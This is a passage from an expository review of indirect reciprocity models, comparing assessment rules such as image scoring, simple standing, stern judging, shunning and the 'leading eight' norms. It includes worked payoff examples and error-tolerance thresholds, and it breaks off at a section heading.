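The models so far assume that no two players meet twice. People in real groups often meet again, and they can then judge a partner by their own experience instead of by reputation. The biologist Gilbert Roberts simulated this choice in 2008. Direct reciprocity outcompeted image scoring as repeat meetings became more likely, but standing could still compete with it.

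Image scoring penalizes even justified refusals. Suppose Anna has helped Ben every time he asked, and then refuses to help a known cheat. If Ben uses image scoring, he now refuses to help Anna and may lose a reliable partner. If he used standing or direct reciprocity, he would keep helping her.

Which kind of reciprocity is easier to sustain also depends on the group. With b/c = 5, direct reciprocity needs the chance of meeting again to be above about a fifth, and reputation needs the share of labels known to be above about a fifth. Neighbours who meet again half the time but hear about only a tenth of what others do can therefore rely only on direct reciprocity, while traders who rarely meet twice but can look up everyone's record need reputation. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) have since built a framework in which players can use both their own experience and that of others.

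### The player who always helps

Standing excuses people who refuse to help the bad, but neither standing (L1) nor simple standing requires them to refuse. Suppose Dan helps everyone, including known cheats. Under these two rules he has a good label as often as a discriminator does, even though he rewards people who never help.

Sigmund (2012) notes that without errors, Dan also earns as much as a discriminator, because discriminators have no bad recipients to refuse. Players like him can then become common by chance. Sasaki and colleagues credit Panchanathan and Boyd with showing how errors end this drift. Once errors make some recipients bad, discriminators save the cost of helping them and still keep their own good labels.

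In the running example under simple standing, a discriminator earns 3.77 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, and Dan earns 3.73. This small saving, 0.98 × (1 − g) or about 0.04, doesn't depend on how many people behave like Dan. If both error rates fall to 0.001, the saving drops to 0.002. Greater accuracy therefore raises cooperation but weakens the selection that keeps discriminators common.

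In a large population even a small advantage is enough, but in a small population chance can outweigh it. As under image scoring, refusers can take over once discriminators fall below about 21% of the population, and there would be little warning.

Here too, a few refusers make the population safer, because they give discriminators more people to turn away. If refusers make up 10% of the population and nearly everyone else is a discriminator, the discriminators' advantage over someone like Dan triples, from 0.04 to 0.12. This protection may not be enough when observers keep private labels. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that in simulations with private labels, none of the leading eight norms could maintain cooperation against unconditional helpers and refusers without further assumptions.

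Consistent standing is stricter with Dan than simple standing is, because he becomes bad when he helps a cheat while in good standing. When labels are public, this lowers his share of good labels from 96% to 93%. He then receives less help, and discriminators earn about 0.20 more than he does, five times their advantage under simple standing.

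## Stern judging: condemning help to the bad

Stern judging differs from simple standing only in that a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Both rules excuse a donor who refuses to help one. When labels are public, the difference doesn't affect a population of discriminators, because they never help anyone they see as bad. In the running example, the share of good players and the average payoff are therefore the same under both rules. The difference matters for unconditional helpers like Dan.

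### From Kandori's labels to stern judging

The idea of penalizing people who fail to penalize others predates the term "stern judging". In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, the economist Kandori (1992) asked how self-interested people could keep cooperating if they constantly changed partners. One of his two answers was collective retaliation, in which anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too.

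In the other answer, everyone carries a public label. Jindani (2019) explains in *Community enforcement using modal actions* that the label gives the number of periods for which others should sanction the player. Players who break the rules receive a positive number, and so do players who meet an offender and fail to sanction them. Mistakes do no lasting harm, because the sanctions end. Ahn and Suominen (1999) call this local information processing in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, meaning that two players' labels and actions today determine their labels tomorrow, whatever the rest of the population is doing. Somebody still has to keep the labels up to date, and Kandori thought that how this would work in practice was perhaps the most important question his paper left open.

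The complexity of Kandori's rule varied with b/c. Pacheco and colleagues, who named stern judging in 2006, note that a version with fixed complexity corresponds to their own rule. The main difference is that Kandori's offenders must wait until their sanctions run out, while under stern judging a player can become good again with the next act. Uchida and Sigmund (2010), in *The competition of assessment rules for indirect reciprocity*, call stern judging KANDORI and simple standing SUGDEN.

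### Tribes with rival norms

Pacheco and colleagues let assessment rules compete to see which one would survive, rather than setting out to test stern judging. Their simulations had 64 tribes of 64 members. Members of a tribe shared one of the 256 third-order assessment rules, but each had their own action rule, one of 16 possible. Labels were public within the tribe. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by b, which varied between sets of runs. Implementation and assessment errors each had a probability of 0.001.

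In each generation, every member met every other member of the tribe once, as donor or recipient with equal probability. Members then copied the action rule of someone in their own tribe, with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. An action rule consists of four instructions, and each had a 1% chance of flipping when someone copied the rule.

Pairs of tribes came into conflict with a probability of 0.01. In the simplest version, the tribe with the higher average payoff won. In another, the tribes tried to outlast each other, and richer tribes could hold out longer on average. The loser's assessment rule then shifted towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and each member of the winning tribe had a 0.5% chance of replacing a member of the losing one. Without this migration, a tribe could get stuck with uncooperative action rules.

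Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b, each with 9,000 generations to settle and another 1,000 for measurement. A verdict counted as fixed in a run if it reached a frequency of at least 98%, and it entered the final rule if it became fixed in more than half of the runs. The resulting rule was stern judging. The form of conflict affected only how quickly the tribes converged, and the result held when the mutation rates and the number and size of the tribes were changed. Because this method counts each of the eight verdicts separately, it does not give the share of runs in which stern judging emerged as a complete rule.

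The winning rule ignores the donor's earlier label, although the tribes could have used rules that consider it. In a separate test, Pacheco and colleagues gave everyone the same assessment rule and let all 16 action rules compete. Stern judging did best over a wide range of b, standing and simple standing did about equally well, and image scoring did considerably worse.

Discriminators earn the same under simple standing and stern judging, so the difference between the two reputation rules must come from the other action rules. Mutation kept introducing those action rules, since about 4% of copied action rules had at least one changed instruction.

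This model includes the competition between groups that Alexander stressed and most later models leave out. Copying a norm verdict by verdict is artificial, as Pacheco and colleagues admit, and real groups need not fight over norms. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, replaced conflict with migration. They studied two groups of discriminators, each with its own assessment rule and its own shared opinion of everyone in both groups. People compared payoffs and sometimes moved to the group of someone who earned more. In most cases everyone ended up in one group, usually the one that was larger at the start. Stern judging was the strongest competitor, and a group that used it could take over even if it started as the minority.

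The payoffs explain why strictness helps a group here. When b = 5 and c = 1, each act of help within a group raises its total payoff by 4. Help from one group to the other shifts the difference between them by 6, because the recipient's group gains 5 and the donor's group loses 1. A group therefore gains on its rival if outsiders think highly of its members while its members think poorly of outsiders. This doesn't imply that people are better off overall.

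Both models also assume that everyone in a group agrees about who is good. Stern judging can't sustain cooperation if people rely only on their private judgments, as *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) notes in reviewing earlier work.

### One good act in every situation

Pacheco and colleagues credit the rule's success to its clarity. In every situation, one act earns a good label and the other a bad one. A single wrong act makes a donor bad and a single correct act makes the donor good again, so punishment and forgiveness are both immediate. Suppose Anna is labelled bad because her car wouldn't start. She can restore her label with the next person who asks her for help, by helping if that person is good or refusing if that person is bad. Under Sugden's mutual-aid rule, she would have to wait until someone good asked her for help.

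Clarity can't be the whole explanation, since image scoring also has exactly one good act in every situation. But when the recipient is bad, image scoring rewards helping, which lowers the donor's immediate payoff, while stern judging rewards refusing, which doesn't. In the running example, a donor who refuses a bad recipient saves 1 and comes out good with probability 0.98, compared with 0.04 for a donor who tries to help. If donors are recipients once before their next turn as donor, that difference is worth another 4.6, so no donor has a reason to break the rule.

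Pacheco and colleagues also point to online trade, where showing only a seller's latest rating produced as much cooperation as showing the detailed history. This is evidence that short records can be enough, but it has no bearing on how to judge people who help the bad.

Forgiveness this easy also lets people who always refuse to help become good whenever the recipient is bad. Simple standing has the same drawback. If everybody refuses, half of the population has a good label at any time. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, point out that a few discriminators who enter such a population will waste help on the people labelled good. Stern judging is therefore better at protecting cooperation than at starting it.

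### What happens to unconditional helpers

Under simple standing, Dan earns only 0.04 less than a discriminator. Under stern judging, he becomes bad whenever he helps a bad recipient. In a population of discriminators, he is good 93% of the time instead of 96%. He earns 3.55, while the discriminators earn 3.77.

Sasaki and colleagues derive the discriminators' advantage in general. If z is the share of discriminators in the population, it is

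(1 − ε) [(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)bz + c] (1 − g).

The b term is the help Dan loses through his bad labels, and the c term is the cost discriminators save by refusing. Simple standing has only the c term.

The advantage also grows as unconditional helpers become more common. They turn bad by helping bad recipients, which adds to the number of bad recipients and so turns more helpers bad. When nearly everyone discriminates, the advantage is just over 0.2. It is 0.23 when half the population helps unconditionally and 0.27 when three quarters do. Under simple standing, it stays at 0.04 however many people help unconditionally. Selection against unconditional helpers like Dan is thus strongest when they are most common, which is also when refusers are most dangerous.

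Greater accuracy weakens this protection, as it does under simple standing. With both error rates at 0.001, the advantage in a population of discriminators is about 0.012, compared with 0.002 under simple standing.

### Stern judging against simple standing

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search for the leading eight could not show which of the two rules would win in a single population, because everyone in their model agreed on each player's label. In Uchida and Sigmund's model, each player judges by their own rule. Everyone sees every act and judges each donor by their latest act. Donors sometimes fail to help, but observers make no mistakes, so two people disagree only if they use different rules.

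Disagreement starts with the unconditional helpers. Suppose Dan helps a cheat. Players who use simple standing still think he is good, but stern judges think he is bad. If a simple-standing player then helps Dan, the stern judges think less of that player too. If a stern judge refuses to help Dan, the simple-standing players disapprove of that judge.

Stern judges are harder on standing players than standing players are on them. A standing player loses favour with stern judges by helping someone they condemn, but a stern judge can help anyone without losing favour with standing players, because helping always earns a good label under simple standing. Stern judges also consider fewer people good, so they help less often.

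Uchida and Sigmund proved that stern judges earn more than standing players whenever there are unconditional helpers and stern judges are at least as common as standing players. The advantage is small. If a fifth of the population always helps and the rest divides equally between the two rules, with b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.02, then by their equations stern judges earn about 0.02 more over one turn as donor and one as recipient. Each rule does better when it is common, because its users approve of each other. In this example, stern judges earn more as long as they make up more than about 36% of the discriminators.

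Neither standing nor stern judging eliminates the other. Standing players also earn more than unconditional helpers, who eventually disappear. After that, nobody helps a bad recipient, which is the only act the two rules judge differently. Both rules then give each player the same label, and they coexist in whatever proportion they have reached. When Uchida and Sigmund added image scoring, it died out or survived only in a population made up mostly of refusers.

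Stern judging therefore has an advantage over simple standing only while some people help the bad. In the tribes of the 2006 model, mutation kept introducing such people. Where nobody helps the bad, selection favors neither rule.

### Shunning

Under stern judging, a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Under shunning, a donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad too, so anyone who meets one becomes bad unless the observer makes a mistake. In the running example, the share good is about 0.34 under shunning, the same as under image scoring. The shares match because discriminators always refuse bad recipients, and both rules count that refusal as bad.

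The two rules part ways when someone deviates. The table compares a population of discriminators with a single newcomer who always helps.

| Assessment rule | Discriminators' share good | Discriminators' payoff | Newcomer's share good | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 3.73 |
| Simple standing | 0.96 | 3.77 | 0.96 | 3.73 |
| Stern judging | 0.96 | 3.77 | 0.93 | 3.55 |
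| Shunning | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Under image scoring, the newcomer earns far more than the discriminators, which was Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. Under shunning, the newcomer's help to bad recipients is wasted, so discriminators have no reason to change. They resist invasion by unconditional helpers, and by refusers, who would earn only 0.10. But cooperation is only about a third of what it could be, which is why shunning is not among the leading eight.

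### Helping an outcast, knowingly or not

Suppose Ben is bad because he refused to help a neighbour in good standing. His house then floods, and Carla takes him in even though she knows what he did. Under stern judging she becomes bad, however good her record was, and other people should now refuse to help her.

L4, another of the leading eight rules, differs from stern judging only in that a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, although a bad donor who does so still stays bad. Le, Bae and colleagues (2025) simulated both rules with private opinions in *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad*. Stern judging split the population into two hostile camps of almost equal size, while under L4 everyone ended up thinking well of everyone else.

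Le and colleagues found that the camps also merged if everybody excused such help only occasionally, provided they did so often enough to affect their opinion of a handful of people. If some people adopted L4 fully and the others kept to stern judging, the split lasted until almost everyone had adopted it.

With public labels, however, L4 loses most of stern judging's protection against people who help every cheat. The rule that excuses Carla's kindness usually excuses Dan as well, because he usually has a good label. In the running example, he is again labelled good 96% of the time, and the discriminators' advantage over him drops from just over 0.2 to about 0.045.

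Suppose that Eva hasn't heard about Ben and gives him a lift. She thinks she is helping a good person, but the observers know he is labelled bad. Uchida and Sasaki work out this case in their model of stern judging. Eva is judged good only if her help fails and the observer judges the failure correctly, or if her help succeeds and the observer makes an assessment error. With the error rates of the running example, her chance of being judged good is about 0.04, compared with 0.98 under simple standing.

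Uchida and Sigmund note that donors who know nothing about a recipient must either trust or suspect that person by default. Trust is much safer here, because most people have good labels. In a population of discriminators, helping a stranger earns a good label about 93% of the time, compared with about 6% for refusing.

Eva's problem also affects the whole population, since donors who trust strangers will sometimes help bad ones. If observers know every label but donors know only half of them, the share of the population that is good under stern judging falls from 0.96 to 0.93. It falls to 0.88 if donors know only a quarter. Under simple standing it stays at 0.96 in both cases, because helping never makes a donor bad. Stern judging therefore still works when donors lack some information, but some donors are labelled bad for helping people they could not have known were bad.

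### Is it wrong to condemn charity?

Many people would call Carla's act charity, and a rule that marks her down for it seems morally odd. The rule also condemns an act that does more good than harm under the model's payoffs, since Ben gains 5 and Carla loses 1.

The usual reply is that these models describe incentives, not ethics. A "good" label only means that discriminators will help its holder. Uchida and Sigmund write the two labels as the Greek letters gamma and beta, and Kessinger and colleagues warn that "social norm" is a technical term in this field and may mean something different in psychology. On this reading, the rule marks Carla down because cooperation is safer when unconditional helpers stay rare, whatever one thinks of her character.

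This safety also reduces payoffs less than it might seem. The average payoff would be 3.92 if everyone helped everyone, and discriminators under stern judging get 3.77. The difference of 0.15 comes from refusing help to bad recipients, and it is the same under simple standing. As long as everyone discriminates and knows the labels, condemning help to the bad doesn't reduce payoffs further, because nobody gives such help.

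I don't think the reply settles the matter, though, because the theorists do make claims about morality.

Pacheco and colleagues introduce indirect reciprocity as the supposed biological basis of morality, and Uchida and Sigmund call assessment rules rudimentary moral systems. If stern judging is meant to explain how people judge each other, it matters whether they actually condemn someone like Carla. In 2010, Uchida and Sigmund knew of no empirical work showing whether stern judging or simple standing was more common. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that observers are uneasy about judging a donor who meets a bad recipient, and that many would rather not do it at all.

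## Which rules are stable when reputations are public

Unlike image scoring, simple standing and stern judging can sustain cooperation despite errors. In two papers, from 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested every norm up to third order to find which other rules do as well. They assumed that reputations are public, which Schmid and colleagues compare to having a central authority judge each act and everyone adopt its verdict.

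### The leading eight

Among the 4,096 possible norms, Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for those under which nearly everyone helps when errors are rare, and under which anyone who acts differently earns less. In their model, donors sometimes fail to help and the public report of an act is sometimes wrong. Eight norms pass this test whenever b is greater than c. (Swapping the words "good" and "bad" throughout a norm changes nothing, so each such pair counts once.)

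Glynatsi and colleagues describe what the eight have in common as four principles:

1. **Keep cooperating.** A good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
2. **Identify defectors.** A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
3. **Justify punishment.** A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
4. **Forgive.** A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good.

A third-order rule consists of eight verdicts. These principles determine five of them, since the second principle applies to both good and bad donors. The other three all concern bad recipients, and each verdict can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

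| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad | help |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
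| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. A donor has reason to help a bad recipient only if helping earns a good label and refusing does not, as happens under L1 and L2.

Image scoring and shunning break the third principle because they label a donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient. Only two second-order rules satisfy all four principles. A second-order rule has to treat good and bad donors alike, so refusing a bad recipient must earn a good label whatever the donor's own label. The two rules differ only in how they judge a donor who helps a bad recipient, whom simple standing labels good and stern judging labels bad.

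Glynatsi and colleagues also list a "secondary sixteen", under which a bad donor refuses a good recipient and becomes good by doing so. Suppose Anna has a bad label and Ben, who is good, asks her for a lift. Under the leading eight she has to drive him to clear her name, but under the secondary sixteen she clears it by refusing. A bad label therefore does less harm. When errors are rare, a player who has one misses b but saves c, so the loss is b − c instead of b. That loss has to exceed the c that a cheat saves, so these norms are stable only if b is more than twice c. With b/c = 5 they are stable too.

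### What a good label is worth

Enumeration works only if there are finitely many norms. It can't cover observers who forgive a certain share of refusals, say one in three, because that share could be any number between 0 and 1. Glynatsi and colleagues avoid enumeration by calculating V, which is how much more a player with a good label can expect to earn in the long run than a player with a bad one.

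Take a second-order rule and a population of discriminators, and leave out implementation errors for now. In each round of the model, a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. Compare a good player with a bad one:

- If they are recipients, the good player gets b and the bad player gets nothing. Both keep their labels, so the good player's future advantage is still V.
- If they are donors, they treat the recipient in the same way and have the same chance of a good label afterwards, because a second-order rule ignores the donor's old label. The advantage is gone.

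Each case has a probability of 1/2, so

V = ½ (b + V) + ½ × 0, which gives V = b.

A good label lasts until the player's next turn as donor. On average, the player is a recipient once before then, so the label brings one act of help.

Helping reduces the donor's payoff by c, and a good label is worth b more to the donor than a bad one. The donor therefore does best to help if helping raises the chance of a good label by more than c/b, and to refuse if it raises the chance by less. A population of discriminators is evolutionarily stable if the increase is more than c/b when the recipient is good and less than c/b when the recipient is bad.

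Implementation errors don't change the bar. A donor who means to help incurs the cost only with probability 1 − ε, but someone with a good label also receives help only with probability 1 − ε, so the two factors cancel. The errors do, however, reduce how much an attempt to help improves the donor's label. In the running example the bar is 1/5 = 0.2, and the four rules compare as follows.

| Assessment rule | Rise in the chance of a good label from trying to help a good recipient | The same for a bad recipient | Discriminators stable? |
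|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.94 | 0.94 | no |
| Simple standing | 0.94 | 0 | yes |
| Stern judging | 0.94 | −0.94 | yes |
| Shunning | 0.94 | 0 | yes |

Image scoring fails because helping raises the donor's reputation by the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad. If a rise of 0.94 is enough to make helping good recipients worthwhile, it also makes helping bad ones worthwhile. This is the exact form of Leimar and Hammerstein's objection, and it holds for all values of b and c.

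Shunning is stable even though about two thirds of its labels are bad, because stability depends only on how much an act changes the donor's chance of a good label, not on how high that chance is to begin with. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that stable norms can support any level of cooperation, so we can infer little about how much people help each other from a proof that a norm is stable. But unconditional help is never stable, because if everyone helps everyone, a good label is worth nothing and no donor has a reason to give up c.

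Part of this result was already known for second-order rules. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak showed in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009) that discriminators are stable under suitable rules if 1 − 2μ is greater than c/b. They call 1 − 2μ the "social resolution", a population's ability to tell good from bad. It is 1 when observers make no assessment errors and 0 when they assign labels by coin toss. The 2025 result extends to third-order rules, other kinds of error and partly random verdicts.

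### Generous scoring, the borderline case

Verdicts that involve chance offer one way to rescue a first-order rule. Suppose observers always approve of help but also forgive some refusals, whoever the recipient is. The more they forgive, the less a donor gains by helping. If they forgive just enough, helping raises the chance of a good label by exactly c/b, and donors earn the same whether they help or refuse. Without implementation errors, the required probability of forgiving a refusal is

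1 − c / [(1 − 2μ) b].

In the running example, this is 1 − 1/(0.96 × 5), or about 0.79, so observers overlook almost four refusals in five. Accounting for implementation errors lowers the value only from 0.792 to 0.787. Schmid and colleagues call this norm generous scoring and compare it to generous tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that sometimes answers a refusal with help.

Forgiveness removes the worst effect of image scoring, the build-up of bad labels, because a discriminator who refuses to help a bad recipient now usually keeps a good label. The share of players with good labels rises from 0.34 to about 0.97, and the average payoff rises from 1.32 to 3.80, slightly more than under simple standing.

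But generous scoring doesn't select for discriminators. Someone who always refuses has a good label 78% of the time and earns 3.80. Someone who always helps has a good label 98% of the time but earns the same, because helping lowers their payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms *equalizers*, because newcomers earn the same as the residents whatever they do. Schmid and colleagues describe generous scoring as stable, and it is in the weak sense that nobody gains by deviating, but since nobody loses either, refusers can spread by chance.

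The balance also requires observers to forgive at the right rate. If they forgive at the rate that suits b/c = 5, refusing is better with every recipient when the true ratio is 4, and helping is better with every recipient when it is 6. Real observers would have to know the benefit, the cost and their own error rate, and adjust their leniency whenever one of these changed.

An equalizer can also hold payoffs at a low level. Glynatsi and colleagues give a second-order example, cautious scoring, in which observers judge acts toward good recipients as in generous scoring. Refusing a bad recipient always earns a bad label, and helping one earns a good label only about 21% of the time. In the running example, the share of players labeled good is about 0.45, and everyone earns about 1.78 whatever they do.

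All of this requires observers to agree on each person's reputation. When they keep private labels, they may forgive different people, and their generosity then creates disagreement.

### How much error the stable rules tolerate

Simple standing and stern judging are well clear of the borderline, and we can calculate how much error they tolerate. With perception errors, when a donor meets a good recipient, observers see a refusal as help with probability δ.

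1. A donor who helps comes out good with probability 1 − μ.
2. A donor who refuses comes out good with probability μ if observers see the refusal, and 1 − μ if they mistake it for help. Together this is μ + δ(1 − 2μ).
3. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good label by (1 − 2μ)(1 − δ).
4. An attempt to help succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so meaning to help raises the chance by (1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)(1 − δ).

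This has to exceed c/b, which means that

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)(1 − δ)].

Simple standing and stern judging have the same threshold because they judge acts toward good recipients identically. Bad recipients add no further condition because refusing to help them is always best. Helping them never improves the donor's label under simple standing and worsens it under stern judging.

In the running example, the threshold is 1/(0.96 × 0.98), or about 1.06. With all three error rates at 0.1, it is 1/(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.54. A benefit of five times the cost is well above both. At that benefit, if donors fail 2% of the time and observers never mistake a refusal for help, discriminators remain stable until observers assign the wrong label almost 40% of the time.

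Long before that point, errors reduce how much people help. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, give the share good for any second-order rule. If a donor comes out good with probability p₁ after meeting a good recipient and p₂ after meeting a bad one, then

g = p₂ / (1 − p₁ + p₂).

Without perception errors, p₂ is 1 − μ under both simple standing and stern judging, and p₁ is (1 − μ) − ε(1 − 2μ). Substituting these gives

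g = (1 − μ) / [1 + ε(1 − 2μ)].

When errors are rare, g is close to 1 − μ − ε, so the errors add few bad labels beyond the ones they cause directly. In the running example, with 2% of each kind of error, about 4% of labels are bad, which matches the g of 0.96 calculated earlier.

| Assessment error μ | Implementation error ε | Perception error δ | b/c must exceed | Share good, simple standing | Share good, stern judging |
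|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Assessment errors raise the threshold the most, because they can label a helper as bad as well as a refuser as good. If perception errors are the only errors in a population of discriminators, everyone stays good, because nobody refuses to help and so there is no refusal to misperceive. The errors then only make cheating more tempting.

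Perception errors affect stern judging and simple standing differently only when other errors have given some recipients bad reputations. If observers then mistake a justified refusal for help, the donor gets a bad reputation under stern judging but keeps a good one under simple standing. Even with every error rate at 0.1, the difference is only about one percentage point.

### Same threshold, different penalties

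Simple standing and stern judging have the same threshold and nearly the same share of good labels, yet stern judging does better in evolutionary simulations, such as the contest between tribes by Pacheco and colleagues. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this is because deviating from the discriminator rule lowers a player's payoff more under stern judging. They compared discriminators with all 15 alternative action rules, setting all three error rates to 0.1 and c/b to 0.2 or 0.6. At both values of c/b, the alternatives on average earned less relative to discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing.

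The running example shows where the gap comes from. Under either rule, a discriminator earns 3.77 and someone who always refuses earns 0.28. Someone who always helps earns 3.73 under simple standing and 3.55 under stern judging. Someone who refuses the good and helps the bad earns 0.24 and 0.06, respectively. Both of these strategies lose about 0.18 more under stern judging, entirely because they help the bad. Of the 15 alternatives to discriminating, 12 help a bad recipient in at least some situations, so most deviations earn less under stern judging than under simple standing.

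The threshold marks the point at which a rare deviant stops losing, but it doesn't reflect the size of the loss above that point, so a loss of 0.04 counts as much as a loss of 4. Any loss is enough to keep the deviant from spreading in the infinite population that Glynatsi and colleagues analyse, but chance can outweigh a small loss in the finite populations of the simulations.

Stern judging also does not have the lowest b/c threshold for stability. With all three error rates at 0.1, the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues give the following thresholds.

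| Norm | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| L7, staying | 1.31 |
| L8, judging | 1.32 |
| L4 | 1.52 |
| L3, simple standing, and L6, stern judging | 1.54 |
| L5 | 1.56 |
| L1, standing | 1.63 |
| L2, consistent standing | 1.66 |

Staying does best because a bad label lasts longer: a bad donor is stuck with it until someone good needs help. A good label is then worth more than b, because losing it can hurt more than once:

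V = b / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2μ)].

When the error rates are 0.1, about 19% of the population is bad under staying, and a good label is worth about 1.18b. In the running example only 4% is bad, so donors rarely get stuck with their current label. A good label is worth 1.04b, and the threshold is 1.02 instead of 1.06.

Under standing and consistent standing, by contrast, bad donors help bad recipients in order to regain a good label. Players with a bad label therefore still get some help, so losing a good label does a player less harm.

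These differences matter only when the benefit of help barely exceeds its cost. A b/c of 5 is far above the thresholds for all eight norms, even with an error rate of one in ten, and the size of the penalty for deviating probably matters more.

### Whether more complex rules do better

The leading eight are the best of the norms that use at most the act and the current labels of donor and recipient, but observers could also consider older labels. *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) added the recipient's previous label, which produces fourth-order rules. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules, including all the simpler ones, and donors can choose among 256 action rules.

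Santos and colleagues simulated populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1. Everyone in a population used the same assessment rule. Labels were public, though players occasionally misremembered one. Players started with random action rules and tended to copy those who earned more, but with a probability of 2% they switched to a random one instead. The researchers then measured the share of interactions in which the donor helped.

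When donors could choose from 256 action rules, about 0.2% of fourth-order reputation rules produced help in more than 90% of interactions. With only 16 action rules, about 2% of reputation rules up to third order had reached that level. Stern judging stayed above 90% with the larger set, but simple standing, which had done well with the smaller one, no longer sustained cooperation.

The successful fourth-order rules followed a pattern in how they treated donors who met recipients whose label had stayed the same, whom Santos and colleagues call "enduring" good or bad. Donors become good by helping an enduring good recipient and bad by refusing one. Good donors stay good if they refuse an enduring bad recipient and become bad if they help one. Of the leading eight, only consistent standing, L5, stern judging and judging fit this pattern. They are the four under which a good donor who helps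 a bad recipient becomes bad, and they also produced the most help.

Santos and colleagues measured complexity by writing each rule as a logical formula and counting the terms in the shortest version. For the three best-known rules, a donor earns a good label in these cases:

- **Image scoring (1 term):** the donor helped.
- **Simple standing (2 terms):** the donor helped, or the recipient is bad.
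- **Stern judging (4 terms):** the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad.

The most complex rules need 32 terms, but no rule with more than four terms did better than stern judging. When players were also penalized for using a complicated action rule, the performance of fourth-order rules fell the most. Remembering the donor's previous label instead of the recipient's didn't help either.

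This is good evidence that condemning help to the bad protects cooperation in small populations with a steady supply of deviants. It is weaker evidence that people would come to use stern judging, because no simulated population could change its assessment rule. The tribes in Pacheco and colleagues' model could change theirs and also ended up with stern judging, but the two studies share two authors and much of their method.

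The stability threshold also predicts little in these results. The staying rule has the lowest threshold of the eight but does not fit the pattern. Under this rule, a good donor who helps a bad recipient remains good, so unconditional helpers lose little, as under simple standing.

### Unseen acts and unknown labels

The cases discussed so far assume that observers see every act and donors know every label, even if some labels are wrong. Kim and Murase distinguish two ways information can be missing, with very different effects.

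In one model, observers see only some acts, and a donor whose act goes unseen keeps the old label. The stability conditions and the share of good players are the same as if observers saw every act, for both second-order and third-order norms. If observers see one act in four, for example, a refusal has only a quarter of its usual chance of changing the donor's label, but the label lasts four times as long on average, so a good one is worth 20 instead of 5 and the two effects cancel exactly.

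This result requires people to stay long enough. Someone who leaves soon after getting a bad label may never get a chance to clear it, so they have little reason to start helping again. The result also requires public labels, since observers who each see different acts form different opinions.

In the other model, which Kim and Murase call reputation fading, the donor and observers all know a recipient's label with probability q, and otherwise none of them do. This makes cooperation harder to sustain. When other errors are rare, it is stable only if qb > c, the same condition that Nowak and Sigmund found for image scoring in 1998.

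For full cooperation, donors must help unknown recipients as if they were good, and observers must approve of donors who help and disapprove of those who don't. Kim and Murase compare this to the legal principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. Under stern judging, Eva got a bad label for helping Ben because the observers knew something about him that she didn't. Here the observers know no more than the donor, so Eva would keep her good label.

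Fading has one benefit, which occurs under shunning. A donor who meets someone unknown can earn a good label by helping, which is impossible with a recipient known to be bad. With the error rates of the running example, the share of people with good labels under shunning rises from 0.34 to about 0.74 if a tenth of the labels are unknown, and to 0.93 if half are. When other errors are very rare, this share approaches 1 with any amount of fading, and shunning becomes one of the stable and fully cooperative norms.

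Kim and Murase also consider donors who punish bad recipients instead of just refusing them. Punishing takes something from the donor and more from the recipient. Suppose the donor loses 0.5 and the recipient loses 4. A player with a bad label then risks losing 5 + 4 = 9 instead of 5, so people need to know only about 11% of the labels instead of 20%. If fading is the only problem, donors lose almost nothing by punishing, because everyone cooperates and there is hardly anyone to punish.

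With other errors, donors have to carry out the threat of punishment. In the running example, about 4% of recipients are bad at any time, mostly by accident. Punishing them all would lower the average payoff from 3.77 to about 3.60, even though cooperation is already stable without punishment. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that whenever refusing help is enough to keep discriminators stable, it also gives the highest average payoff.

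Punishing is better than refusing to help only in a narrow range of error rates, where labels are too unreliable for refusal to work but reliable enough that most of those punished deserve it. In one example, helping costs the donor c = 1 and gives the recipient b = 2, while punishing costs the donor 0.5 and the recipient 2. Refusing is best as long as observers assign the wrong label less than 25% of the time, and punishing is best between 25% and about 29%. Above that, the population earns more if nobody helps or punishes anyone. If the harm to the recipient rises from 2 to 2.5, punishing is not best at any error rate.

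## What disagreement between observers does to each rule

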